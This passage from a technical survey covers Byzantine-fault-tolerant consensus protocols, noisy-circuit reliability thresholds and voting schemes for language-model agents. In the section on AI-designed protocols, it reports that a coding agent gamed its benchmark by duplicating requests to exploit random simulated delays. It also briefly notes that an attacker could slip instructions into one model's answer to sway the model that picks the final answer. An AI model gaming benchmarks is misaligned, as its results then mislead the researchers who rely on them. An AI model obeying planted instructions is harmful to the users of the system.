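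Bad luck alone is a manageable risk. If each round succeeds with probability 1/2, the chance of no agreement after 20 rounds is about one in a million. More rounds reduce that chance, but never to zero. Attiya and Censor proved in *Lower Bounds for Randomized Consensus under a Weak Adversary* that the probability of not finishing within k(n−f) steps is at least 1/c^k for some constant c. Message delay is a bigger problem, because deadlines are set in seconds and, without a limit on delay, even one round can take any length of time. A guarantee of acting within 20 milliseconds therefore requires an assumption about how fast messages travel.

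A default action does not remove this difficulty. Suppose four flight computers hold their course if they have not decided by a deadline. One may decide to climb just before the deadline, while the others hold their course because the messages they need arrive just after it. The computers would also have to agree on whether to use the default, and they can't do that any more reliably than they can agree on the original decision.

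A default works if it is safe whatever the other components have decided. For example, if any one controller can cut the power to a warehouse robot, the controllers don't have to agree before stopping it. But a single faulty controller can then stop the robot at any time, so the designer has given up availability to avoid needing agreement.

When a system cannot safely stop, as with an unstable aircraft, designers can build a network whose delays are predictable enough to justify a synchronous protocol, which assumes that messages arrive within a known time limit. They then depend on that limit for safety as well as speed, because a late message can make honest components disagree. Predictable delays are harder to arrange for language-model agents, whose response times vary with the length of the answer and the load on the servers. If the limit were short enough for fast control, many healthy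 agents would count as faulty, and extending it to include nearly all of them could make the decision too late to use.

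## How working protocols reach agreement

Most systems that tolerate Byzantine faults run on ordinary networks, so their designers assume partial synchrony. The protocols in these systems all rely on the same counting argument about quorums, which are groups of voters.

### Why quorums overlap

With 3f+1 replicas, a protocol can wait for at most 2f+1 votes, because up to f faulty replicas may never vote. Any two groups of 2f+1 replicas share at least f+1 members, because their sizes add up to 4f+2, which is f+1 more than the total number of replicas. At most f of the shared members are faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest replica never votes for two conflicting requests in the same step, so two conflicting requests cannot both get 2f+1 votes.

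With four replicas, a quorum is three. Any two quorums share at least two replicas, and only one of those can be a liar.

### PBFT

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol, usually called PBFT, that uses this rule and was fast enough for a file server. One replica, the primary, puts requests in order, and the others are backups. Suppose there are four replicas, numbered 0 to 3. Replica 0 is the primary, replica 3 is faulty and silent, and a client asks for a deposit.

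1. **Pre-prepare.** Replica 0 gives the deposit the number 7 and tells the backups. A backup accepts this only if it has not already accepted a different request as number 7 from the same primary.
2. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts tells all the other replicas. A replica has "prepared" the deposit once it has the primary's message and matching messages from two backups, counting its own.
3. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the deposit tells all the others. A replica with three such messages, counting its own, carries out the deposit as soon as it has carried out requests 1 to 6.

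The client accepts the result after f+1 matching replies, here two.

If the primary is the faulty replica, it may send replica 1 a deposit as number 7 and send replicas 2 and 3 a withdrawal with the same number. The withdrawal can still get three supporters, but the deposit cannot, because replica 2 or 3 would have to support both requests.

The commit step protects the decision if the primary fails. Once a replica has prepared the deposit, no other request can become number 7 under this primary, but that replica may be the only one that has prepared it. A new primary might not receive its report and could give the number to another request. Three commit messages show that at least two honest replicas have prepared the deposit. A new primary must collect reports from three of the four replicas, so it receives a report from at least one of those two.

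Backups replace the primary when a timer runs out before they have carried out a request. Each sends a report of the requests it has prepared, with the messages that prove it. The next replica in numerical order takes over once it has three reports, counting its own. It proposes the reported requests again under their old numbers and fills any gaps with requests that do nothing. The backups check these proposals by working them out from the same reports, so a faulty new primary cannot drop the deposit unnoticed. If the new primary also fails, the backups wait twice as long before the next change.

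These waits add up. *Shipwright* (2025) tested a single PBFT decision among seven replicas while the network dropped every replica's commit messages under the first primary. Clients got an answer after two, four or eight seconds, depending on how many malicious replicas were next in line to become primary.

When nothing fails, four replicas exchange 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 messages for each request. In general, n replicas exchange 2n(n−1) messages, or 19,800 for 100 replicas. Primaries can reduce the number of messages per request by ordering many requests at once.

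Castro and Liskov ran their tests on four 133-megahertz workstations. A request that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, compared with 0.82 without replication, an overhead of 309 percent. In a test that imitated software development, their replicated file system took 64.5 seconds. That was 26 percent longer than the same system took without replication, but only 3 percent longer than the standard file system of the time, which spent time writing data to disk before replying.

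Much of the speed came from replicas using message authentication codes, short codes computed with a key that two machines share, instead of digital signatures. On a processor of the time, a signature took 43 milliseconds and a code took about 10 microseconds. The tests covered only fault-free operation, and the software could not yet replace a faulty primary.

### HotStuff

In PBFT every replica writes to every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of replicas. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) instead has replicas send their votes only to the leader, its name for the primary. The leader merges 2f+1 votes into one threshold signature and sends this certificate to everyone. With 100 replicas, a decision takes 693 messages, plus 99 reports to a new leader. With n replicas, replacing a leader takes on the order of n signatures, compared with n³ in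 PBFT.

HotStuff's drawback is that it takes seven message delays to reach a decision after the leader makes a proposal, while PBFT takes three. Two of the four extra delays occur because votes pass through the leader, and the other two come from an extra round of voting.

Yin and colleagues explain why two rounds of voting are not enough. A new HotStuff leader builds on the most recent certificate reported to it, without forwarding everyone's reports. Suppose there are four replicas and only two rounds, and replica 1 receives a certificate for proposal X. It locks X, so it rejects conflicting proposals unless they come with a newer certificate. The network delays the certificate to the others. The next leader receives reports only from the other three replicas, one of which is faulty, and proposes Y. Replica 1 refuses to vote for Y, and the faulty replica withholds its vote until the other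 two give up and move on. The faulty replica then votes, which completes a certificate for Y, and one other replica receives that certificate and locks Y. This sequence can repeat forever without the replicas reaching agreement.

With the extra round, a replica locks a proposal only after 2f+1 replicas confirm seeing its certificate. At least f+1 of them are honest, so every later leader hears from at least one of these honest replicas and can make a proposal that the locked replica will accept. The leader could instead wait for the longest possible network delay, as in the blockchain protocol Tendermint, but this makes the system slow even when the network is fast.

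The extra round does not have to reduce the number of decisions per second. In the pipelined version of HotStuff, one round of voting serves as the third round for one proposal, the second round for the next proposal, and the first round for the newest.

### Blocks that cite one another

A single leader has to send every request to all the other replicas, so its network connection can limit the whole system. According to *Clownfish* (2026), the key to higher throughput is using every replica's bandwidth. In one approach, all replicas propose blocks of requests at the same time, and citations between blocks count as votes.

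*Bullshark* (Spiegelman, Giridharan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four replicas. In each round, every replica publishes a block that cites at least three blocks from the previous round. The replicas broadcast their blocks in a way that prevents equivocation, so two honest replicas never hold different versions of a block. Every second round has a leader chosen in advance, whose block is called the anchor. Each block in the next round that cites the anchor counts as a vote for it, and a replica that sees f+1 votes, here two, commits the anchor.

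Because replicas may receive blocks at different times, replica 1 may receive two votes for anchor A and commit it while replica 2 has received only one. Each block in the next round cites at least three of the four possible blocks from the voting round, so it must cite at least one of those two votes. A chain of citations therefore leads from every later anchor back to A. When replica 2 commits a later anchor, it follows the citations, finds A and places it before the later anchor. If no chain leads back to an earlier anchor, no honest replica can have committed that anchor, so replica 2 can safely skip it. Each replica then uses a fixed rule to order the other blocks that the anchors cite, directly or indirectly.

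The replicas agree on an order using only the blocks, with no extra messages and no procedure for replacing a leader. They do need timers, to give a slow anchor time to arrive. Bullshark runs on Narwhal, a system that distributes the requests separately. The blocks contain only fingerprints of the requests, with enough signatures to prove that any replica can fetch the data. Spiegelman and colleagues measured 125,000 transactions per second and a latency of two seconds with 50 replicas.

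Much of that latency comes from certifying each block before others can cite it. *Mysticeti* (Babel, Chursin and colleagues, 2023) removes this step, so a replica signs its block and sends it out once. A faulty replica can now get two versions of a block into the graph, but an honest replica supports only one of them. A version can commit only if 2f+1 blocks in the next round support it, and because quorums overlap, at most one version can get that many. Blocks from several replicas can commit in every round, and replicas can quickly skip the places of crashed peers.

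| Protocol | Who proposes | Message delays without faults | How replicas vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | One primary | 3 | Each replica writes to all the others |
| HotStuff | One leader at a time | 7 | Replicas write to the leader, which combines the votes |
| Bullshark | All replicas | 6 | Citations between certified blocks |
| Mysticeti | All replicas | 3 | Citations between signed but uncertified blocks |

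### How fast they are

Babel and colleagues report that median latency on Sui, a blockchain with 106 independently run validators (its replicas), fell from 1,900 milliseconds to about 400 when it switched from Bullshark to Mysticeti.

*Finding Nemo-Nemo* (2026) compared Mysticeti and Bullshark with a similar design that tolerates only crashes. With ten replicas and 32-byte commands, Mysticeti and the crash-tolerant design each processed at least 600,000 commands per second, and Bullshark processed 450,000. Mysticeti's latency was 180 milliseconds higher than the crash-tolerant design's, and Bullshark's was 1,200 milliseconds higher. In that test, Mysticeti's protection against replicas that send false messages added some delay but caused little or no loss of throughput.

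Designs based on primaries can also be very fast. In tests with 4 to 43 replicas, *DispersedBFT* (2026) measured up to 7.4 million transactions per second for RCC, which runs several primaries in parallel. Every protocol that could use either authentication codes or signatures was still faster with authentication codes. HotStuff became somewhat faster as the number of replicas grew, because a leader can ignore the slowest 14 of 43 replicas but only the slowest one of four.

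Block graphs need much more processing in large systems. With 100 replicas, each round has up to 100 blocks with at least 67 citations each, so every replica must process about 6,700 citations. Xie and colleagues found that the throughput of such protocols falls sharply once there are several tens of replicas. They used secure enclaves to reduce the number of citations, while *Clownfish* makes the graph itself sparser.

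Extra replicas can also reduce latency. *Orcaella* (2026) needs only two message delays, but it requires 5f+3c+1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine faults and c additional crashes. Tolerating one Byzantine fault and one crash therefore takes nine replicas. The larger quorums can cancel the gain if they have to include a distant region that a protocol with 3f+1 replicas could leave out, because waiting for that region's votes takes longer than the step saved.

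### Performance under attack

A protocol can satisfy safety and liveness and still be useless during an attack, because liveness only means that an answer eventually arrives. Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) showed in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* that a single faulty client or server could make PBFT and three other protocols "virtually unusable". Slides by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues give the throughput in operations per second. A dash means the slides list no result.

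| Protocol | No faults | Faulty client | Flood from clients | Faulty primary | Faulty replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 62,000 | 0 | System crashed | 1,000 | 250 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,000 | 0 | System crashed | System crashed | 0 |
| Q/U | 24,000 | 0 | System crashed | – | 19,000 |
| HQ | 15,000 | – | 4,500 | – | System crashed |

A faulty client can exploit PBFT's authentication codes. A client attaches a separate code for each replica, so it can send a valid code for the primary and invalid ones for the backups. The primary then proposes a request that the backups cannot verify, and they may replace it even though it did nothing wrong. A faulty primary can slow the system more simply, by ordering each request just before the backups' timers run out. Every client has to wait, but the backups never have a reason to replace the primary.

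Clement and colleagues designed the Aardvark protocol to keep working through such attacks. Clients sign their requests, so a request is valid for every replica or for none. Replicas also change primaries regularly and replace a primary early if its throughput falls too low. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) argued in *Prime* that protocols should guarantee a level of performance under attack as well as eventual progress. Their protocol limits the delay that malicious servers can cause. These measures make fault-free operation somewhat slower.

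Newer protocols often have a fast path for good conditions, and an attacker can exploit it. *AutoPilot* (2026) examined a fast path that needs votes from all 3f+1 replicas. Without them, the protocol falls back to a slower path after a timeout. When f replicas delayed their votes by 200 milliseconds, latency was 313 percent higher with the default settings than with the best settings, which turned the fast path off. AutoPilot therefore learns which settings to use as conditions change.

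Other designs reduce their dependence on any one leader:

- **Switching paths:** In *Cassandra* (2026), f replicas delayed their messages by 50 milliseconds. HotStuff's latency rose by nearly 300 percent, but Cassandra's rose by only 40 percent because its replicas could switch paths when the leader was slow.
- **Changing the number of leaders:** *Barnacle* (2026) uses fewer leaders in each round when slow ones hold up decisions, and adds more when the network recovers.
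- **Running leaders in parallel:** With 16 replicas in *HYDRA* (2025), malicious clients who sent conflicting transactions reduced throughput by 7.3 percent and raised latency by 21.2 percent.

These results are much better than those of 2009, but they cover only the attacks the researchers tried. *Barnacle* calls testing under real Byzantine behaviour an open problem. New attacks also keep appearing. *Beluga* (2025) describes one that slows many modern protocols by making replicas request blocks they would normally receive without asking. *Beluga*'s designers helped the Sui team add a defence against it.

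Babel and colleagues prioritized speed during crashes, arguing that Byzantine faults are rare. Nobody had observed equivocation on Sui's main network in the previous year. That record is a reasonable basis for tuning a blockchain whose validators risk losing business if they misbehave, but it is weaker evidence that Byzantine faults would be rare in a system of AI agents that an attacker can hijack through the text they read.

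### Protocols designed with AI

Optimizations can also introduce errors. Yin and colleagues note that Zyzzyva, which was the fastest protocol in the 2009 table when there were no faults, later turned out to violate safety.

AI can now help design protocols and find such errors. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) equipped a coding agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol with notes on 22 papers about agreement protocols, a code framework, and tools for writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In about 24 hours, and at an estimated cost of $198.69, the agent went through 20 rounds of search, produced a new protocol called A-greement and proved it safe. Without these aids, a similar agent improved only slightly on existing protocols, and many of the protocols it tried stopped working after crashes they should have tolerated.

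A-greement uses 2f+1 replicas and tolerates only crashes, not Byzantine faults. Burgelin and colleagues compared it with the fastest existing protocol for each workload, using six simulated networks with five or nine replicas:

| Share of writes | Change in mean latency | Change in latency of the slowest 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12.2 percent lower | 13.8 percent higher |
| 5 percent | 33.3 percent lower | 30.1 percent lower |
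| None | About the same | About the same |

The gains come mainly from letting a single nearby replica answer a read. When half the requests were writes, reads took 56.5 milliseconds, compared with 115.0 for the best alternative, but writes were slower. This method would not be safe with Byzantine faults, because one faulty replica could give its users false answers. PBFT requires 2f+1 matching replies for a read that skips the ordering steps.

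While writing Lean proofs for existing crash-tolerant protocols, the agent also found four unreported flaws. Two were in optimizations from *EPaxos Revisited* and let replicas carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two were in the Bodega protocol. In one, a client writes the value 7 to an empty entry. One replica receives the others' confirmations of the write before the leader does, and returns 7 to a reader. The leader, still waiting for those confirmations, then returns an empty entry to the next reader. In the other, a client that retries a delayed write can cause it to happen twice, overwriting a newer value.

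A-greement had inherited one of Bodega's flaws, which the researchers removed. They also had to stop the agent from gaming the benchmark. The simulated network gave every message its own random delay, so the agent sent each request twice to the same machine and used whichever copy arrived first. This would help little on a real network. The final proof covers the safety of a model of the protocol but not its liveness, and people still had to check that the code matched the model.

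Early work also applies AI to Byzantine protocols. Burgelin and colleagues cite a Byzantine broadcast protocol that people designed and proved with substantial help from a language model, though nobody has implemented it. They also cite Agora, a system of AI agents that inspected the code of four protocols, including HotStuff and Bullshark, and reported 15 new logic errors.

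## Reliable computation from parts that fail at random

Byzantine protocols tolerate f faulty components whatever those components do, but they need extra replicas and messages to do so. Many faults are much less coordinated. A chip or a language model may occasionally give a wrong output, independently of the others. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine made entirely of such parts could still compute reliably. This is difficult because the part that combines the outputs by vote is as unreliable as the parts that produce them.

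### Von Neumann's majority gate

A gate is a small part of a circuit that reads a few bits and outputs one. A majority gate reads three bits and should output the value that at least two of them share. Suppose every gate outputs the wrong bit with probability e, independently of the others, and each input to a majority gate is wrong with probability p, also independently.

At least two of the three inputs are wrong with probability 3p²(1−p) + p³, which equals 3p² − 2p³. Call this M. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. The new error probability is therefore

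(1−e)M + e(1−M) = e + (1−2e)(3p² − 2p³).

If each majority gate fails with probability e = 0.01 and 81 separate copies of a calculation are each wrong with probability 0.2, a layer of 27 three-input gates reduces the error probability to 0.112. Nine more gates reduce it to 0.044, three more to 0.016, and a final one to 0.011. Further layers would bring it down to about 0.0103, but never below 0.01, because the last gate itself fails that often.

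The method stops working when e reaches 1/6. To see why, let d = 1/2 − p, which measures how much better a bit is than a coin flip. In terms of d, the formula becomes

new d = (1−2e)(1.5d − 2d³).

Suppose each gate takes a majority vote of three independent inputs and flips its output with probability e, and let d be how far each input's error rate is below 1/2. A perfect vote changes d to 1.5d − 2d³, and the gate's own noise then multiplies the result by 1 − 2e. At e = 1/6 that factor is 2/3, which exactly cancels the 1.5, so the 2d³ term makes d shrink with each layer until the output is no better than a coin flip. Below 1/6, the error settles at a level that rises steeply with e: 5.9 percent for e = 0.05, 14.6 percent for e = 0.10 and 31.1 percent for e = 0.15.

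### Exact thresholds

Von Neumann alternated layers of gates that compute with layers of majority gates that correct errors. He proved that if each gate fails with probability e below 0.0073, this design is reliable in a weak sense, meaning that it can compute every function with some fixed error probability below 1/2, however large the circuit.

Later researchers found exact limits for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the limit on e, the probability that a gate fails, is 1/6 for formulas of three-input gates, even if the designer may use any kind of gate. A formula for a function of many inputs has to be deep, so at least one input must pass through many gates to reach the output. When e is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves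 that input better than a majority gate, and majority gates gradually lose it.

Hajek and Weller's method works when every gate fails with exactly the same probability e, which must be below 1/6 and known to the designer. It passes each intermediate result through majority gates until the result's error rate settles, then computes the next step with a gate designed for inputs with that error rate. If gates may also fail with probability less than e, Hajek and Weller showed only that the highest tolerable e lies between 0.08415 and 1/6.

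Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates*, extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs k. A perfect vote among five inputs multiplies a small d by 1.875 instead of 1.5, so it can make up for more noise. The general limit is

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (k−1)/2 items from k−1.

Gates with an even number of inputs are harder to analyse because votes can tie. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a noise limit of (3−√7)/4, about 0.08856, for formulas made only of two-input NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and without noise such gates can compute any function. In *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Unger (2007) showed that allowing all other two-input gates does not raise this limit. Unger's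 proof also covers formulas that receive perfect inputs, which Evans and Pippenger's upper bound did not.

| Gates in the formula | Reliable computation is possible for e below |
|---|---|
| Two inputs | 0.08856 |
| Three inputs | 0.16667 |
| Five inputs | 0.23333 |
| Seven inputs | 0.27143 |

General circuits can send one gate's output to several others, and their exact limits are harder to find. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) presents an upper bound that Evans and Schulman proved earlier. A gate that fails with probability e passes on at most a fraction (1−2e)² of the information it receives about an input. A gate with k inputs can collect information along k paths, but once k(1−2e)² falls to 1, the extra paths no longer make up for the loss. With three-input gates this happens at e = 0.211, so the limit for circuits lies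 between 1/6 and 0.211. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) still cites these two bounds.

The same argument shows that noise makes computation slower. With three-input gates and e = 0.1, a circuit for a function of very many inputs must have about 68 percent more layers than the minimum without noise. With e = 0.01, it needs about 4 percent more.

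### How many extra gates

If a function can be computed with N perfect gates, it can always be computed with order N log N noisy ones, provided the probability e that a gate fails is small. All N intermediate results have to be right, so each may be wrong with probability only about 1/N. The error of a vote falls exponentially with the number of copies, so order log N copies of each result are enough.

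Some functions need the logarithmic factor, including parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov published a proof of this in the 1970s, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found questionable steps in it and gave a new one. They treat part of each gate's noise as occurring on the wires leading into the gate. If an input enters the circuit on m wires and each wire flips its bit with probability δ, then all m copies are wrong with probability δ^m. A single wrong input changes the parity, so with n inputs δ^m must be no more than about 1/n. For δ = 0.01, a million inputs need at least three wires each, and a trillion need at least six.

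Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that for "almost all" functions, a circuit of noisy gates only needs to be a constant factor larger than a noiseless one. This result has limited practical use because almost all functions need exponentially large circuits even without noise, so they aren't computed in practice. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular useful function can be protected with few extra gates.

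### Uniform arrays and quantum computers

Von Neumann had to assume that the wiring between his gates was free of errors. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, objects that this wiring needs longer wires as the circuit grows, and longer wires fail more often. He instead built a reliable computer from a single row of identical cells, each reading only its own state and its two neighbours' states. Groups of cells simulate larger cells, groups of those simulate still larger ones, and the cells continually repair this structure. The structure is needed because, with simple voting among neighbours, two wrong cells side by side would keep each other wrong. The extra space and time grow only as a power of the logarithm of the size of the computation.

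Quantum computers have a similar problem, but they can't vote among copies because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. In the 1990s several groups proved the quantum threshold theorem. If every operation fails with a probability below some constant, a quantum computer can run for as long as required, with overhead that again grows as a power of a logarithm. The method spreads one logical qubit, the quantum version of a bit, over many physical qubits and checks them for errors without reading the stored value. In 2024 Google showed experimentally that hardware can be good enough for this to help store a qubit, though the experiment did not compute with it. Enlarging the code from 3×3 to 5×5 to 7×7 data qubits roughly halved the logical error rate each time, reaching about 0.14 percent per cycle with the largest.

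### Long chains of language-model steps

When a language model works through a long task, one wrong step can spoil everything after it, as in a deep circuit. If each step is wrong 1 percent of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 0.004 percent of the time.

Unlike von Neumann's machine, a language-model system can count votes with ordinary software, which almost never makes a mistake. The limit of 1/6 then does not apply, and voting between two possible answers helps as long as each vote is right more than half the time.

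Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. Software collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other.

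Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the wrong answer with probability

e^k / (e^k + (1−e)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues estimated the model's error rate at about one in 1,000 for answers of normal length and used k = 3. At that rate, a vote fails about once in a billion steps, so the whole task fails about 0.1 percent of the time. At an error rate of 1 percent, the task would fail in about two runs out of three with k = 3 and in about one run in 90 with k = 4.

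The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s log s. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Because long answers rarely match exactly, the computation required rises exponentially with the number of steps given to each call.

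The errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer removed many of these errors, but one step still took 18 votes. In the paper's sample answers for this step, the model twice mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one, and so proposed the same illegal move.

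More votes do not help if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If 60 percent of answers at some step contain the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the mistake 77 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 98 percent of the time. The puzzle suits voting because the prompt gives the strategy and every step has one short correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only execution and left open how to apply the method to steps that require insight.

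Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, show that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable in the worst case if the system can only sample answers and never learns whether a step was right. A perfect check on each step removes the factor, because the system can retry until an answer passes. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an estimated error of 4.9 percent per step. Without votes or checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. In another set of 100 chains, the system checked every four steps and redid any group that failed. One chain failed, and the system used the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain on average, compared with 16 for a single pass. But the check relied on a program that combined the arithmetic for each group of steps, which is rarely possible for ordinary office work. Error rates also varied sharply from one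 step to another, so a single value of e did not describe the model well.

Gates in a reliable circuit vote on copies of the same work, but agents in a hierarchy usually do different work, so dividing a task among many agents does not by itself protect against random failures. Each handover can also lose information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 550 cases in which a research agent's search returned a single result. The agent mentioned that result in its next turn only 57 percent of the time.

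### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, propose having AI models vote on answers in business tasks such as checking invoices and routing support tickets. Their system splits a task into small actions and gives each action to five models. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group has at least 60 percent of the votes, another language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise the system asks for more answers, up to 13. According to the paper, this reduces an error rate of 5 percent to 3.4 errors per million actions, the standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma.

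The figure of 3.4 comes from a formula for independent errors, but the formula does not support it. With 13 votes and an error rate of 5 percent, a majority is wrong about once in a million actions, but the system usually stops after five votes. Under the published 60 percent rule, three matching wrong answers out of five win immediately, and at least three of the five are wrong about 1,160 times per million actions. The paper sometimes describes a stricter rule, under which a three-to-two vote leads to more sampling. Even then, at least four of the first five answers are wrong about 30 times per million. The true rate could be lower if wrong answers seldom match, but Patel and colleagues do not report a large enough count of errors to show this. Shared errors between models would raise the rate. With the paper's own correlation of 0.08 between different models, its bound allows about 4,000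 errors per million.

Patel and colleagues also say they treat wrong answers as crash faults, and that this is why 2f+1 models are enough instead of 3f+1. But a crashed model sends nothing, whereas a wrong answer counts as a vote. If three of five models crash, the other two still give the right answer, but if those three return the same wrong answer, it wins by three votes to two. If models could fail only by crashing, a reliable collector would need just f+1 of them, since any answer it received would be right.

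The number 2f+1 is still correct for this design. A single collector receives every vote, so a faulty model cannot send conflicting votes to different peers, and f+1 right answers outvote f wrong ones even if the faulty models are malicious. The models do not need to agree among themselves, which would require 3f+1.

The guarantee therefore depends on the collector, which in this system is less reliable than simple counting software. The embedding model may put two invoice totals that differ by one digit in the same group. A single call to a language model then chooses between them, and no vote checks that choice. An attacker who controls one of the five models could also write an answer that resembles the others but contains instructions to the model that makes the final choice. The planner that splits the task into actions is also unreplicated, and voting on each action cannot correct a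 bad plan.

### Faults that an attacker chooses

With von Neumann's method, a circuit with a million gates and e = 0.01 can still give the right answer almost 99 percent of the time, even though about 10,000 gates fail at random in every run. But an attacker who controls only the last gate can make the answer wrong every time.

Protecting the last gate does not stop an attacker who can choose which copies to corrupt. Suppose all the majority gates are perfect and arranged in ten layers, with 3^10 or 59,049 copies of the original calculation feeding the first layer. If a random 20 percent of the copies are wrong, or nearly 12,000, the final result is almost certain to be right. But an attacker needs to corrupt only two of the three inputs to the last gate, two of the three inputs to each gate that feeds those, and so on. This requires corrupting only 2^10 or 1,024 copies, less than 2 percent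 of the total. With 20 layers, 0.03 percent is enough. A single vote among all 59,049 copies would force the attacker to corrupt 29,525 of them, but it would need a reliable part that can read every copy.

The proofs for random faults assume that such attacks don't happen. Gács allows some dependence between errors, but requires that any particular set of m errors occurs with probability at most p^m, where p is small. With p = 0.01, ten particular errors occur together with probability at most 10^-20. An attacker who controls those parts can produce all ten errors in every run. A threshold for e therefore gives no value of f, because it holds only if an attacker has almost no control over which parts fail.

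The million-step system has the same weakness. An attacker needs to corrupt only one step, for example by changing the text the model reads there. If the change leads every call to the same wrong move, that move is three votes ahead after three calls. A larger k would only add more calls that return the same wrong move.

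## Averaging values when some are corrupt

Some systems do not need exact agreement. It may be enough for clocks to agree within a microsecond, or temperature readings within a hundredth of a degree. In approximate agreement, every honest component starts with a number and outputs a number. The honest outputs must lie within a chosen distance of one another and between the lowest and highest honest inputs. Without signatures, this still takes 3f+1 components, as the earlier proof showed, but the method is much simpler.

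### Drop the extremes, then average

In each round, every component sends its value to all the others. It then drops the f highest and f lowest of the values it holds, counting its own, and adopts the average of the rest. If a faulty component's value survives, it must lie between two values from non-faulty components, because the other f−1 faulty components cannot account for all f values dropped at either end.

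Suppose three honest components have values 10, 11 and 12, and a fourth, faulty component sends 0 to the first and 100 to the third. The first holds 0, 10, 11 and 12, drops 0 and 12, and averages the rest to get 10.5. The third holds 10, 11, 12 and 100, drops 10 and 100, and gets 11.5. The second component's new value lies between 10.5 and 11.5, whatever the faulty one sends it. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values has shrunk from 2 to 1, and it at least halves in every later round, so after eight rounds it is below 0.01. With only three components, dropping the highest and lowest values leaves the median, and a faulty component can keep the other two apart forever, as the faulty clock did in the SIFT example.

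Trimming works well for numbers that a system uses directly, such as a clock setting. It is less useful when a program uses the number to choose between two actions, because nearly equal numbers can lead to opposite commands, as the altimeter readings did.

Approximate agreement also avoids the FLP impossibility result, which covers only exact agreement. According to *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* (2019), n components, f of them faulty, can reach approximate agreement with no limit on message delay if and only if n > (m+2)f, where each value is a list of m numbers. For single numbers, this is the usual n > 3f. The requirement grows with m because the outputs must stay within the region that the honest components' lists span. A list of a billion numbers would need more than a billion components for every faulty one.

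### When some faults are milder

The 3f+1 rule treats every fault as equivocation, which is wasteful if most faults are milder. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, a paper mainly about faults that move between components, give a more precise condition for methods that trim and then average. They credit it to Kieckhafer and colleagues:

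n > 3a + 2s + b

Here a is the number of components that send different values to different recipients, s is the number that send the same false value to everyone, and b is the number whose fault is obvious to everyone, such as those that send nothing.

With one fault of each kind, the condition requires seven components instead of the ten needed for three equivocators. Suppose the four honest values are 10, 11, 12 and 13. One faulty component is silent, one sends 50 to everyone, and one sends 0 to some peers and 100 to others. Each honest component ignores the silent one and drops the two lowest and two highest of the remaining six values. A component that received 0 is left with 11 and 12 and moves to 11.5, while one that received 100 is left with 12 and 13 and moves to 12.5. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 3 to 1.

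Six components would not be enough. If the three honest values are 10, 12 and 12 and the consistent liar sends 10, the equivocator can send 0 to the first honest component and 100 to the other two. After trimming, the first still has 10 and the others still have 12, so their values never change.

### Training with corrupted workers

Large models train on many machines at once. In the standard theoretical set-up, which *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) also uses, a server sends the current model to n workers. Each worker uses its own sample of data to compute a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, indicating how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The server combines the gradients into one update and repeats the process.

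The usual way to combine them is to average, but one corrupt worker that knows the other gradients can then produce any average it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that fixed weights do not help either, because no linear combination of the gradients tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Researchers have proposed several replacements:

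- **Coordinate-wise median:** the server takes the median of the workers' numbers for each parameter separately.
- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter, the server drops the f highest and f lowest numbers and averages the rest. As *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out, it has to know how many workers may be corrupt.
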